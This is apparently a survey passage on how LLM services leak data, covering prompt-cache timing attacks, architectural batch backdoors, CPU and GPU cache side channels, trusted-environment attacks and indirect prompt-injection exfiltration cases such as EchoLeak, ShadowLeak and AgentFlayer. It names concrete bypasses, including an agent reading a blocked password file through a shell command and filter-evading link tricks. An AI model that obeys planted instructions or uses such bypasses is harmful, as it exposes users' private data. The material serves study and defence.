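An attacker could wait for the count to fall before each guess. This succeeded 76.5% of the time in a test that reset the count before every guess and kept the victim's text in the cache. *Mirage* argues that other traffic would push the text out during the long waits. This argument is weaker for a provider that promises to keep cached text for a day.

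### Reading a hit through other requests

Gu and colleagues suggested delaying responses to cache hits until they look like misses, and noted that the provider would still save computing time. *Where the Savings Go* shows that this saving also leaks information, because when the server finishes one request early, every request queued behind it can start earlier.

The attacker sends a burst of requests containing random text, with the guess in the middle of the burst. If the guess hits the cache, the requests behind it finish sooner. On an otherwise idle server, a hit on 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind the guess finish 68 or 69 milliseconds earlier. The attacker can ignore the answer to the guess, so delaying that answer doesn't stop the attack.

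The experiment replayed recorded traffic from a commercial service on one vLLM server at up to half the server's capacity. With a single guess, the attacker could tell whether a text of at least 256 tokens was in the cache, with an advantage of at least 0.98, where 1 means the attacker is always right. In another test, the attacker knew when the victim had asked a question and had to identify which of four passages the server had retrieved first. The attacker was right 85% to 97% of the time.

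The attack can confirm a complete guess but did not reconstruct unknown text. It would suit someone who has a leaked draft of a merger announcement and wants to know whether a service has processed it. It is less suited to searching through many candidates. If one in 1,000 is in the cache, a positive result may be right as little as 14% of the time, given the measured error rates. The attack also failed more often on busy servers, because other traffic had pushed the victim's text out of the cache.

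Random delays have to be long to hide this signal. Reducing the attacker's advantage to 0.1 required adding an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds to every response. Another defence, CacheSolidarity, marks a block after another tenant first uses it. It still exposed that first use, and an attacker could also read the marks.

Mirage has the property that the attack in *Where the Savings Go* exploits, although the paper does not test Mirage. Mirage delays answers only for the text under suspicion and lets the server continue at full speed, so unrelated requests behind a hit should still finish early. The near-zero attack success rates for Mirage apply to attackers who time their guesses directly.

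The paper also proves that any speed-up a customer can notice from another customer's text leaks information, so sharing without leakage can benefit only the provider. It therefore recommends a separate salt for each group of users who trust one another.

Commercial services now generally limit caches to an account, workspace or organisation, but this may not separate people who share an account. If a bank sends all its customers' questions through one account, the provider normally sees a single tenant and may reuse text cached for one customer when processing another's question. *KeyPooling* (2026) describes the same problem at relays, companies that resell access to models. vLLM and SGLang can already separate users, but the relay has to pass on which user sent each request. A bank has to do the same, or turn caching off for prompts that contain customers' data. Gu and colleagues suggest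 that a company can also set up separate organisations for groups of employees who should not see one another's information.

### Leaks inside a batch

A faulty or malicious model can also mix up requests that a server runs together in a batch. The requests form the rows of one large table of numbers, and in a correctly built model, each row of the output depends only on the same row of the input.

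In 2025, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, in work from Google DeepMind, showed that someone who can alter a model's architecture can break the separation between requests processed in the same batch. The architecture is the sequence of calculations the model performs, rather than the values it learns in training. An architectural backdoor adds a few calculations that copy data from one request's row in the batch to another's. An attacker whose request is in the same batch as the victim's can then read the victim's input or output, or control the answer the victim receives. The backdoor is more a covert channel than a side channel, because someone built it deliberately. It threatens organisations that download a model from an untrusted source and run it for several users.

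The researchers also found more than 200 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that accidentally leaked information between rows of a batch. The cause was dynamic quantisation, which saves memory by rounding numbers while the model runs. If the model sets the rounding scale from the largest number in the batch, one customer's request can slightly change the results of another's. A shared scale carries far less information than a deliberate copy, so these accidental leaks are much harder to exploit than a backdoor.

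One defence is an information-flow check, which labels each row of the input and follows the labels through every calculation to prove that no row of the output depends on another customer's row. An operator can run it before putting a model into service, and it needs no examples of known backdoors. The check covers only the model's own calculations, so a model that passes can still leak through the timing of a shared cache.

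## Leaks through shared processors, memory and graphics cards

The operating system normally stops programs on the same computer from reading each other's memory, but the programs still compete for the same hardware. One program can time its own work to find out which parts of the hardware another is using. An attacker who does this needs neither network traffic nor access to the model server's KV cache.

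### How a program watches a processor cache

The processor cache is small, so loading one program's data into it often pushes out another program's data, which then takes longer to read.

In an attack called Prime+Probe, the attacker fills the cache with its own data, waits while the victim runs, then reads its data again. A slow read means the victim used that part of the cache. The fastest cache on a typical Intel or AMD processor has 64 compartments, called sets, and the address of the data determines which set it goes into. The attacker therefore learns which sets the victim used, but not what the victim read.

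Flush+Reload gives a clearer signal but works only on memory that the attacker's program shares with the victim's. Programs that use the same software library usually share one copy of its code. The attacker removes a piece of that code from the cache and later times how long it takes to load. If it loads quickly, the victim has run it since it was removed.

### Turning token numbers back into text

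A language model produces each token as a number, and a program called the detokenizer looks up the matching text in a table. The lookup runs on the main processor even when the model runs on a graphics card. Different tokens are stored in different places in the table, so the memory addresses it reads depend on the text.

The popular program llama.cpp keeps this table as a simple array. If the array starts at the beginning of a 4,096-byte memory page and each entry takes up E bytes, looking up token number r touches

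cache set = ⌊(r × E mod 4,096) / 64⌋,

where "mod" means the remainder after division. With 32-byte entries, tokens 1,000 and 1,001 both fall in set 52, and token 1,002 falls in set 53. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens puts about 500 in each set, so one observation cannot identify a token.

*Detokenization Leaks* describes how to recover text from these ambiguous signals. Two of its five authors, Roy Weiss and Yisroel Mirsky, also worked on the attack that reconstructs answers from token lengths. The new attack has four steps:

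1. The attacker uses Flush+Reload on the tokenizer library to detect when the victim is about to look up a token. This caught 97.66% of 1.2 million lookups, with no false alarms.
2. Prime+Probe then measures all 64 sets. On the desktop test machine, the best moment was 8 microseconds after the trigger.
3. Software sorts the measurements into 64 groups, each with its own symbol.
4. A language model translates the sequence of symbols into text, much as it would translate a foreign language.

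The attacker needs to run a program on the victim's machine, but the program doesn't need administrator rights. It has to share a processor core with the detokenizer, which is possible when the processor runs two threads on each core (Intel calls this Hyper-Threading). It also has to send its own prompts to the model to learn which measurements go with which tokens. Ollama, a common tool for running local models, accepts prompts from any program on the machine by default. Learning this took 250 unusual requests and about six minutes, or 7,650 ordinary-looking requests and about three hours. The attacker has to repeat the learning whenever the model server restarts.

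The table shows how often a judging model counted a reconstruction as successful. An opening is the first 32 tokens of an answer.

| Test | Phi-3-mini | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| General chat, opening | 61.6% | 44.5% |
| General chat, whole answer | 87.4% | 74.8% |
| Medical advice, opening | 63.9% | 51.6% |
| General chat, opening, newer Intel processor | 38.4% | 32.0% |
| OpenClaw agent in live use, opening | 30.1% | Not reported |

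Llama-3 was harder to attack, probably because its vocabulary is four times as large, so more tokens share each cache set. The OpenClaw test, which used a popular open-source agent running a local model, is the best guide to a real attack, because in the other tests the researchers matched recorded cache measurements to texts from existing datasets.

The judge was also lenient. *Detokenization Leaks* describes a success as a reconstruction with equivalent meaning, but the judge was told to accept general-chat reconstructions with the same topic, structure or style. It passed one about cyanobacteria and fungi when the original was about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome. Even so, 18.4% of Phi-3-mini's reconstructed general-chat openings on the desktop matched the original exactly, which is a serious leak for an owner who chose local hosting for privacy.

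Earlier cache attacks needed less common conditions. *I Know What You Said* (2025) targeted the table that converts tokens into the model's internal numbers. Attacking this table exposes the user's prompt as well as the answer. According to *Detokenization Leaks*, the attack works only if the lookup runs on the main processor and the attacker shares the model's data in memory. A model that fits entirely on a graphics card is not vulnerable to this attack, but its answers still have to be detokenized.

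### Timing between graphics cards

Cloud companies often rent the graphics cards in one server to different customers. Each card has its own memory, but all of them can also use the server's main memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* that a customer on one card can detect activity on another by timing reads from main memory.

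The attacker's program repeatedly reads its own block of main memory and times the reads with the graphics card's clock. It needs no administrator rights, performance counters or access to the victim's model. Both cards use the same memory controller, so the attacker's reads slow down when the other card writes to main memory.

The delay depends mainly on how many different memory pages the victim touches. At a steady 4 gigabytes a second, writes spread over a large area slowed the attacker's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, while writes to a small area hardly affected them. The likely cause is address translation. A hardware unit looks up each new page in tables that are also in main memory, and these lookups add to the traffic. The signal disappeared when the researchers switched translation off on one machine and returned when they switched it back on.

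The attack targeted offloaded models, which keep part of their data in main memory because the graphics card has too little memory of its own. The attacker could detect when a model was generating text and how long it took, but could not read the text.

| What the attacker inferred | Victim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model was generating | A model with 1.5 billion parameters | 88.5% balanced accuracy |
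| Length of the answer, set by the researchers | Five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters | Rank correlation of 0.95 to 0.998 |
| Length of the answer, with the model free to stop | A model served with SGLang | Rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.80 |
| Whether the model refused | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 95.5% balanced accuracy |
| Whether the model refused | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 65% and 82% in two runs; a third failed |

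Balanced accuracy gives both possible outcomes equal weight, so guessing scores 50%. A rank correlation of 1 means the attacker ordered the answers by length without error.

Refusals are detectable only if they are shorter than ordinary answers. There was no detectable signal on Mistral-7B, which answered forbidden requests at full length, and the attack was unreliable on Llama-3.1-8B.

Song, Cao and colleagues report other limits. The high length correlations come only from runs in which the attacker could tell where each request began and ended. The attacker could do this in six of nine fresh runs on the three larger models, and requests a second or less apart merged into one. The main memory also had to be busy. The attacker could create that load, but the operator might notice. When the task was only to sort answers into short, medium and long, the attack did no better on most models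 than a crude measure of how busy the victim was.

The attack failed on a standard vLLM server that moved cached data to main memory in short bursts, with detection at chance in all four configurations tested. The results therefore matter most to customers who rent a single graphics card and run a model too large to fit on it.

### What local hosting removes and leaves

When a model runs on the user's own computer, outsiders cannot observe traffic between the two over a network. If staff reach a locally hosted model over an office network, someone on that network can still measure packets. An agent's web searches also still go out over the internet. With local hosting, no other customers share the caches or graphics cards.

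Another program on the user's machine, such as a code editor add-on that appears harmless, could still run the attack in *Detokenization Leaks*. The side channel adds little if the program can already open the user's saved conversations. It matters more when the operating system confines the program or runs it under another user's account.

Insiders also remain a threat, since an administrator can usually read a program's memory directly, without a side channel. Someone close to the device may also be able to measure its electromagnetic emissions. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) reports inferring 1,024 prompts from such measurements, with an average similarity in meaning to the originals of 0.82. But every prompt asked the model to say "hello" and one other word. The attack recovered "pregnancy" but turned "influenza" into "influen". The test shows that emissions can reveal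 a sensitive word in a fixed sentence, but gives little indication of how well the method would work on ordinary conversations.

### Separating programs and restricting timers

A dedicated machine keeps strangers' programs away from the model, but the owner still has to control what else runs there. Turning off Hyper-Threading stops the attack in *Detokenization Leaks*, because no other program can then share the core while the detokenizer runs. *Detokenization Leaks* estimates that this reduces the processor's performance by 25% to 35%. Restarting the server or shuffling the table more often reduces performance less, but an attacker can learn the new layout in only six minutes.

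The operator of a shared server can place customers on cards that use different memory controllers. In tests by Song, Cao and colleagues, a victim on the same controller slowed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds, compared with 0.3 nanoseconds for a victim on a different controller. The victim can also disguise how much memory it is using by touching a constant 256 megabytes. With this defence, an attacker trying to tell two workloads apart did no better than chance. The test did not cover answer length, which the attacker infers from how long the writes last, so touching a constant amount of memory may not hide it.

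Restricting timers would make some cache attacks harder, because reading data from the fastest cache can be only a few processor cycles quicker than fetching it from elsewhere. But the attack between graphics cards uses the card's own clock, so a coarser processor clock would not stop it. Disabling performance counters, another common recommendation, would not stop it either.

### Trusted execution environments

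A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor whose memory even the machine's administrator cannot read. Intel's version for whole virtual machines, TDX, encrypts the memory and controls how the host computer can interact with it. Cloud companies offer these environments to customers who want to keep their prompts secret from the provider.

In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) recovered prompts from a TDX machine without breaking the encryption. They attacked the tokenizer, which turns the user's text into token numbers before the model runs. The tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table by following a chain of entries that depends on the text. The host can temporarily block pages of the protected machine's memory and detect which page the tokenizer tries to read. Cache measurements then narrow the location to a 64-byte line.

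The recovered prompts were on average 91.5% similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% similar for Gemma 3. A confidential graphics card offers no protection, because tokenization happens on the main processor. Restricting timers would not help much either, because the attacker controls the host and one of the four measurement methods works without a timer.

Intel and AMD do not promise to prevent this kind of leak. Hornetz and colleagues note that Intel's threat model for TDX explicitly excludes side channels in the processor's internal workings. Intel's security announcement *TDXRay* (2026) calls the leak "architecturally permitted observation" and recommends fixing it in the software that runs inside the protected machine. AMD's bulletin on the same research, also titled *TDXRay*, describes the techniques as already known, documented and out of scope for AMD's own technology. Designers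 who build on these environments may also leave the problem unaddressed. *SpliTEE* (2026), which combines a trusted environment with an untrusted graphics card, acknowledges that side channels may leak data but treats defences as out of scope.

Intel added a defence against single-stepping, in which the host interrupts the protected machine after each instruction to take a measurement. *TDXploit* (2025) exploited a flaw in that defence and achieved single-stepping with over 99.99% accuracy, higher than before Intel added the defence. Insiders with physical access could also listen to the connection between processor and memory. CyberInsider reports that researchers extracted cryptographic keys from Intel and AMD environments this way, with equipment costing less than $1,000.

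### Memory access that does not depend on the text

Intel recommends a software fix, which is to make a program access memory in the same way whatever data it handles. The simplest method is to read the whole table for every lookup and keep only the entry needed. For a table of 128,000 entries of 32 bytes, this means reading about 4 megabytes per token. That takes 0.4 milliseconds at 10 gigabytes a second, compared with the 20 milliseconds a model might need to generate the token. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer for Llama 3.2 whose memory accesses do not reveal the text, and found its overhead acceptable. The same approach should protect the detokenizer.

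Protecting the tables does not protect the model's own calculations. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) exploits a speed-up used by some serving programs. For any token, many of the model's internal units, called neurons, produce zero, so these programs save time by not reading the data those neurons would have used. The host can watch which data such a program reads and infer which neurons were active.

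Each neuron gives one bit of information, so 15 well-chosen neurons could in theory distinguish 2¹⁵ = 32,768 tokens, enough for the smallest vocabulary tested. Some tokens produced the same pattern, however, so Jo and colleagues used their own copy of the model to try the most likely tokens first. By watching 100 neurons, they recovered prompts and answers almost perfectly on five models. The attack slowed the service by 3.7% to 7.2%.

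The attack requires the weights of the underlying model, which anyone can download if the model is public. It also requires a server that runs at least part of the model on the main processor and uses this speed-up. When a simulated graphics card handled the most frequently active half of the neurons, the attack still worked perfectly on three models but failed almost completely on OPT-6.7b.

An operator can turn the speed-up off, but may lose up to half the speed. Storing the model's data in a random order inside an encrypted file would hide which neuron is which, although an attacker who can send prompts could still work out the order. Jo and colleagues consider constantly reshuffling the data a more principled defence, but one with higher overhead.

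## How outside content steers a model and extracts data

An indirect prompt injection changes what a model does, whereas timing, packet sizes and hardware traces only reveal something about its work. The attacker places instructions in outside content, such as an email or a web page, and a model that reads the content follows them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and its name. It showed that a stranger could attack a model remotely through its prompt, where researchers had assumed that the attacker would be the user typing it. Greshake and colleagues tested the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on applications they had built on GPT-4.

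### Why a model follows planted instructions

When a bank's AI assistant answers an employee's question about a customer's letter, the application joins its standing instructions, the question and the letter into one sequence of tokens. Software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that instructions hidden in the letter can then steer the model, because it cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from.

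Applications do mark where each part begins and ends, and developers train models to give the operator's and user's instructions more weight. But the markers are just more tokens in the same sequence. The training makes the model less likely to obey the letter, without ruling it out. At each step the model calculates

P(next token | standing instructions, question, letter),

and the letter has to affect the result, or the model could not summarise it. The developer wants the letter to change what the model reports but not what it tries to do, and the formula makes no such distinction.

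A similar weakness in databases, called SQL injection, let a customer type a command into a form and have the database run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the customer's data separately. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that natural language, by contrast, has no fixed format against which a program could check incoming text.

Ordinary documents also contain many legitimate instructions, such as a payment deadline in an invoice or the commands to run in an installation guide. An assistant that ignored every instruction in outside content would be useless for much of the work that involves such documents, so an attacker can try to make planted text look like part of a normal task.

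### From planted text to harm

Suppose a lender uses an assistant to review loan applications. An attack could proceed in four steps:

1. An applicant uploads a bank statement that contains an extra passage in tiny white letters, addressed to the software that will read the file.
2. A loan officer asks the assistant to summarise the file and assess the risk. The application extracts all the text, whatever its colour, and adds it to the prompt.
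3. The model treats the passage as part of its task and follows it.
4. The assistant does something the loan officer did not ask for and would not want.

The harm depends on what the assistant can do. If it can only write text, it might leave out the missed payments and call the applicant low-risk, which is a biased answer. If it can edit the lender's records, it might raise the applicant's credit limit, an unauthorized action. If it can read other applicants' files and contact outside websites, it might send their details to the attacker, which is exfiltration.

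An attacker can bias a model's answer even if the model has no tools. Greshake and colleagues warned that attackers could make a model summarise a document wrongly, hide particular sources or insert undisclosed advertising. In their tests, the model sometimes ran further searches to find support for the planted claim. The loan officer is unlikely to notice a biased assessment without reading the file, which the assistant was meant to make unnecessary. The assessment also creates no unusual network request or database change that a security team could find later.

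In August 2025, the security firm Zenity demonstrated unauthorized actions by an AI assistant in a series called AgentFlayer. Specially written entries in a customer database made Salesforce's Einstein assistant redirect customer contacts to domains the attacker controlled, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*.

One attack can have several effects. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. Many products log the assistant's actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long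 and complex for most users to check.

### Routes into the model

Anyone can publish a web page and use search-engine tricks to help agents find it. In November 2025, the security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in a page that posed as a guide to connecting two business programs. Willison describes how Google's Antigravity, a programming tool, read the page, collected passwords and code from the developer's files and sent them out through its browser. Antigravity blocked its agent from opening the password file with its normal tools, so the agent read the file with a system command.

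*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found real websites with hidden instructions meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The sites are evidence of attempts, but they don't show how many agents paid. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for these attacks.

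Anyone who knows a user's email address can put text in their inbox, and anyone who can send them an invitation can put text in their calendar. In January 2026, a user asked the email program Superhuman to summarise recent messages. Willison recounts that one message contained instructions that made the assistant send the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical ones, to an attacker's online form. Superhuman fixed the problem.

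Anyone who can share a file with the user, or persuade the user to upload one, can attack through a document. Another AgentFlayer demonstration used a Google document containing white text in the smallest font size. The document was in the victim's Google Drive, which the victim had connected to ChatGPT. When the victim asked for a summary of a meeting, ChatGPT searched the drive for access keys and sent them to an outside server. According to The Decoder, OpenAI quickly patched the method, which could move only small amounts of data, not whole documents. That is still enough to steal an access key, which may open a much larger system.

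The OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes this attack as requiring no user interaction. The victim did not have to click on anything suspicious, but did have to ask ChatGPT a question. The entry also describes the system as exploited to cause harm, although researchers carried out the attack as a demonstration. Incident counts from such databases therefore do not measure how often criminals succeed.

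Customers and strangers can write to many company databases, as the transfer that carried instructions into Bunq's assistant showed. Salesforce offers companies a website form that turns each enquiry into a sales record. In September 2025, Noma Security showed that when an employee asked Salesforce's Agentforce assistant about a planted enquiry, the assistant also collected and leaked the email addresses of other potential customers.

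A tool's results may contain text written by strangers. In an AgentFlayer attack on the programming assistant Cursor, the attacker emailed a company's support desk, and the company's software automatically turned the email into a ticket for its programmers. When a programmer asked Cursor to look into the ticket, Cursor at least sometimes searched the company's code for an access token and sent it to the attacker. Cursor's maker told Zenity that this was a known issue and advised users to connect only to tools with trusted content. Willison considers this advice difficult to follow because attackers have so many ways to get text to a model.

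Attackers can also use tool descriptions. An agent reads these to decide which tool to use, so whoever publishes a tool can put instructions to the model in its description, and the model may read them before anyone has run the tool. Researchers at Invariant Labs published a demonstration of this in April 2025. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised*, by rawveg, uses it as a warning about connected tools.

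Images can carry instructions that people cannot see. In October 2025, the security team at the browser company Brave tested Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, by hiding faint text in a picture on a web page. When a user took a screenshot and asked about it, Comet followed the hidden instructions, looked up the user's email address on an account page and opened a web address that contained the email address.

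An assistant with a memory saves notes for later conversations, so anyone whose content it reads may influence what it saves. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* describes an image, generated by ChatGPT, that made Claude Opus 4.7 save false memories about its user. The image was a puzzle, a format that tends to work on models that reason before they act. Because the false memories persist, they can affect future chats in which the image does not appear.

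Messages from other agents are only as trustworthy as the content those agents have read. Greshake and colleagues described how an assistant that reads and sends email could copy a planted instruction into its outgoing messages, where the recipients' assistants would read it and do the same. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Cohen and colleagues examined worms that spread this way across networks of agents.

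### Images, links and trusted websites

A web address can carry data as well as point to a page. If an assistant puts an account number into the address of an image, the program displaying the answer contacts that address to load the image, and the server records the account number. A link works the same way, except that the user has to click it.

In January 2025, the security firm Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. In Reddy and Gujral's reconstruction, an outsider sent an email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files. Instructions in the email led Copilot to put confidential details into an image address in its answer.

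The attack got past several safeguards. Microsoft screened incoming text for injected instructions, so the email was worded as a request to its human recipient. Copilot's filter removed outside links from its answers but missed those written in a less common notation. The browser blocked images from unknown sites, so the image's address pointed to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside page on request. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee saw at most what looked like a broken image.

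Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security published its findings in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while a US government database listed it at 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

Greshake and colleagues tested prompt injection attacks on Bing Chat two years before EchoLeak, and Dziemian and colleagues cite several demonstrations on live products from 2024. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate how new EchoLeak was when they call it the first known case of someone using a prompt injection to extract data from a production system and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. EchoLeak itself extracted data only in researchers' tests.

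Several other attacks also depended on an address that the product's maker had approved.

| Product | Approved address | How the attacker could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak, 2025) | A Microsoft Teams service | It would fetch any outside page |
| Salesforce Agentforce (September 2025) | A domain that Salesforce had let expire | The researchers registered it themselves |
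| Google Antigravity (November 2025) | A public site for testing web requests | Anyone can create a page there that records visits |
| Superhuman (January 2026) | Google's domain for documents | Forms on that domain store data sent in a web address |
| Claude Cowork (January 2026) | Anthropic's own API | Files uploaded with the attacker's key go to the attacker's account |

In each case, a list of approved addresses limited where data could be sent first, but not who could read it there. Willison, who collects such reports, describes another variation from May 2026. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send emails to the user's own inbox without asking for approval. Those emails could contain images from outside sites, and opening such an email could send the attacker download links for the user's files.

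### Tool calls and the choice of pages

An agent with a web browser or an upload tool can contact the attacker's server itself, without needing an image. In a 2025 attack called ShadowLeak, a crafted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature find sensitive messages in a user's Gmail account and visit a web address containing them. The researchers reported that it worked every time in repeated tests. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, it might leave no trace in the user's browser or their company's security records, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out.

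Anthropic had designed Claude's page-fetching tool to prevent this. Claude was supposed to open only web addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that it could not make up an address and put data in it. Willison (2026) describes a way around this rule that Ayush Paul published in July 2026. The tool could also open links on pages it had already fetched, so an attacker's website could supply the addresses.

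Paul built a website for a fictional coffee shop and showed one version of it only to Claude. That version claimed that Claude had to identify its user by following links, one letter at a time. Claude chose the links using facts it remembered from earlier conversations, and its choices spelled out the user's name, home city and employer in the site's log. According to dyb, in *The Read-Only Lie*, the user had never told Claude the city, and Claude had inferred it from the name of a high-school programming event.

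Each page offered 27 links, one for every letter and one for a hyphen. A choice from 27 options carries at most

log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits,

so the roughly 30 visits that dyb estimates for the attack could carry about 143 bits. Offering fewer links would slow this down without stopping it. If each page had only two links, five visits would be enough for one character, because 2⁵ = 32 is more than 27, and the same details would take about 150 visits.

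The attack resembles a side channel because the pattern of requests carried the information. The attacker's pages had offered every address, so checking the addresses one by one revealed nothing wrong. dyb classes the attack as a covert channel, which fits better because Claude was following instructions to spell out the details. Unlike the sender in an ordinary covert channel, though, Claude had been deceived by a stranger.

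Anthropic fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from following links on the pages it fetches. It paid Paul no reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. As a result of the fix, Claude can no longer use the tool to click through a manual or a multi-page article.

dyb lists six disclosures about Anthropic's products between October 2025 and July 2026 and counts six different channels. Three of them involved the same service for uploading files, however, including the Claude Cowork attack of January 2026. Restricting that service after the first disclosure had evidently not closed it to later attacks.

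Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that has the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. He recommends removing one of the three, which is done through permissions and system design. Removing outside communication would have stopped EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and Paul's attack. It would not help the lender whose assistant had misjudged an applicant, because the biased assessment goes to the lender's own loan officer.

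### How often attacks succeed

An attack's success rate means little unless the reader knows how many attempts were made and whether the attacker could learn from failed ones. Some tests replay a fixed set of known attacks, while others use an adaptive attacker who sees how the model responds and tries again.

Dziemian and colleagues report the results of a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made 271,588 attack attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate at 0.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 8.5%. Participants knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause, could read the conversation up to that point and could see the model's reply. They usually also had to keep the attack out of the model's final answer.

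Real attackers rarely know that much, and Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. But the rates also include beginners' failed attempts. A few skilled participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the results, and they presumably did better than average. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan test, in which a single "very strong" attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5. The rate was 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100.

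Anthropic published newer figures in July 2026 in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5. One test replayed 1,130 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, chosen because they had worked on several models. The attacker could not adapt them to the model being tested.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
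| Muse Spark (Meta) | Not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | Not given | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | Not given | 43.9% |

If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If attempts were independent, a 3.1% success rate per attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol would give about 38% after 15 attempts, almost twice the 20% that Anthropic measured. The measured figure is probably lower because some scenarios are easy to attack and others very hard, so the successes are concentrated in the easy ones. A bank that tests its own assistant therefore learns more from knowing which tasks failed than from the average across all tasks.

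These comparisons come from a company that sells one of the models, although outside organisations helped build the test. OpenAI's own results rank its three models in the opposite order. In an August 2026 update, attacks hidden in outside content succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The two tests used different attacks and environments, and OpenAI may have changed the models in between. A buyer cannot use either ranking to tell which of the three will be safest in a particular product.

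Anthropic also ran tests that it describes as adaptive. The results below are for Opus 5 with extended reasoning on. A scenario counts as broken if even a single attempt at an attack succeeds.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a computer's screen | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
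| Web browser | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 129 scenarios |

The attackers' freedom to adapt varied between tests. In the programming test, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had trained on the same scenarios but against earlier models, so it had not learned from Opus 5's responses. For the screen test, Anthropic tuned the attacker directly on the test cases. The browser test used attacks by professional testers in environments prepared in advance.

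The browser result, in which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, prompted The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result depends on "auto mode", an optional setting that combines classifiers for incoming text with a check on the agent's actions. Anthropic compared the model with no safeguards and with auto mode. Its Claude Cowork product always runs some safeguards, so a customer who leaves auto mode off gets a level of protection between the two, which the table does not show. By the usual rule for zero events, the result is also compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

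The improvement since the start of 2026 is still large. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6, released in February, was operating a computer's screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. The second figure equals 11 of 14 scenarios, compared with one of 14 for Opus 5 in July. Progress has been less steady in programming. The same February report gave a 0% attack success rate there, while attacks on Opus 4.8 later succeeded 7.03% of the time in Anthropic's programming test, perhaps because the test had become harder.

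How safe a model appears also depends on the skill of the attacker testing it. OpenAI trained an attacking model called GPT-Red through self-play, in which it learned from repeated contests, and tested it against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from Gray Swan's competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI has kept GPT-Red internal. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two published methods of training such attackers failed against leading models because the attacker never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. Most criminals therefore lack access to the strongest automated attacks for now.

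Zenity Labs showed at a security conference in August 2026 that attackers could still hijack AI browsers from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, according to the OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026). Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times with new scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a further three-week public contest, with large prizes, to attack agents as companies deploy them. This contest should give a better idea of the risk in finished products than tests of a model alone.

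A low success rate offers less protection when an attacker can reach many people at once. If 0.2% of attempts succeeded and an attacker sent one email to 10,000 people whose assistants would read it, 20 attacks would succeed on average. The number could be far from 20, because the same text sent to the same product tends to work either often or hardly ever. However, a provider can notice a mass mailing more easily than a single message.

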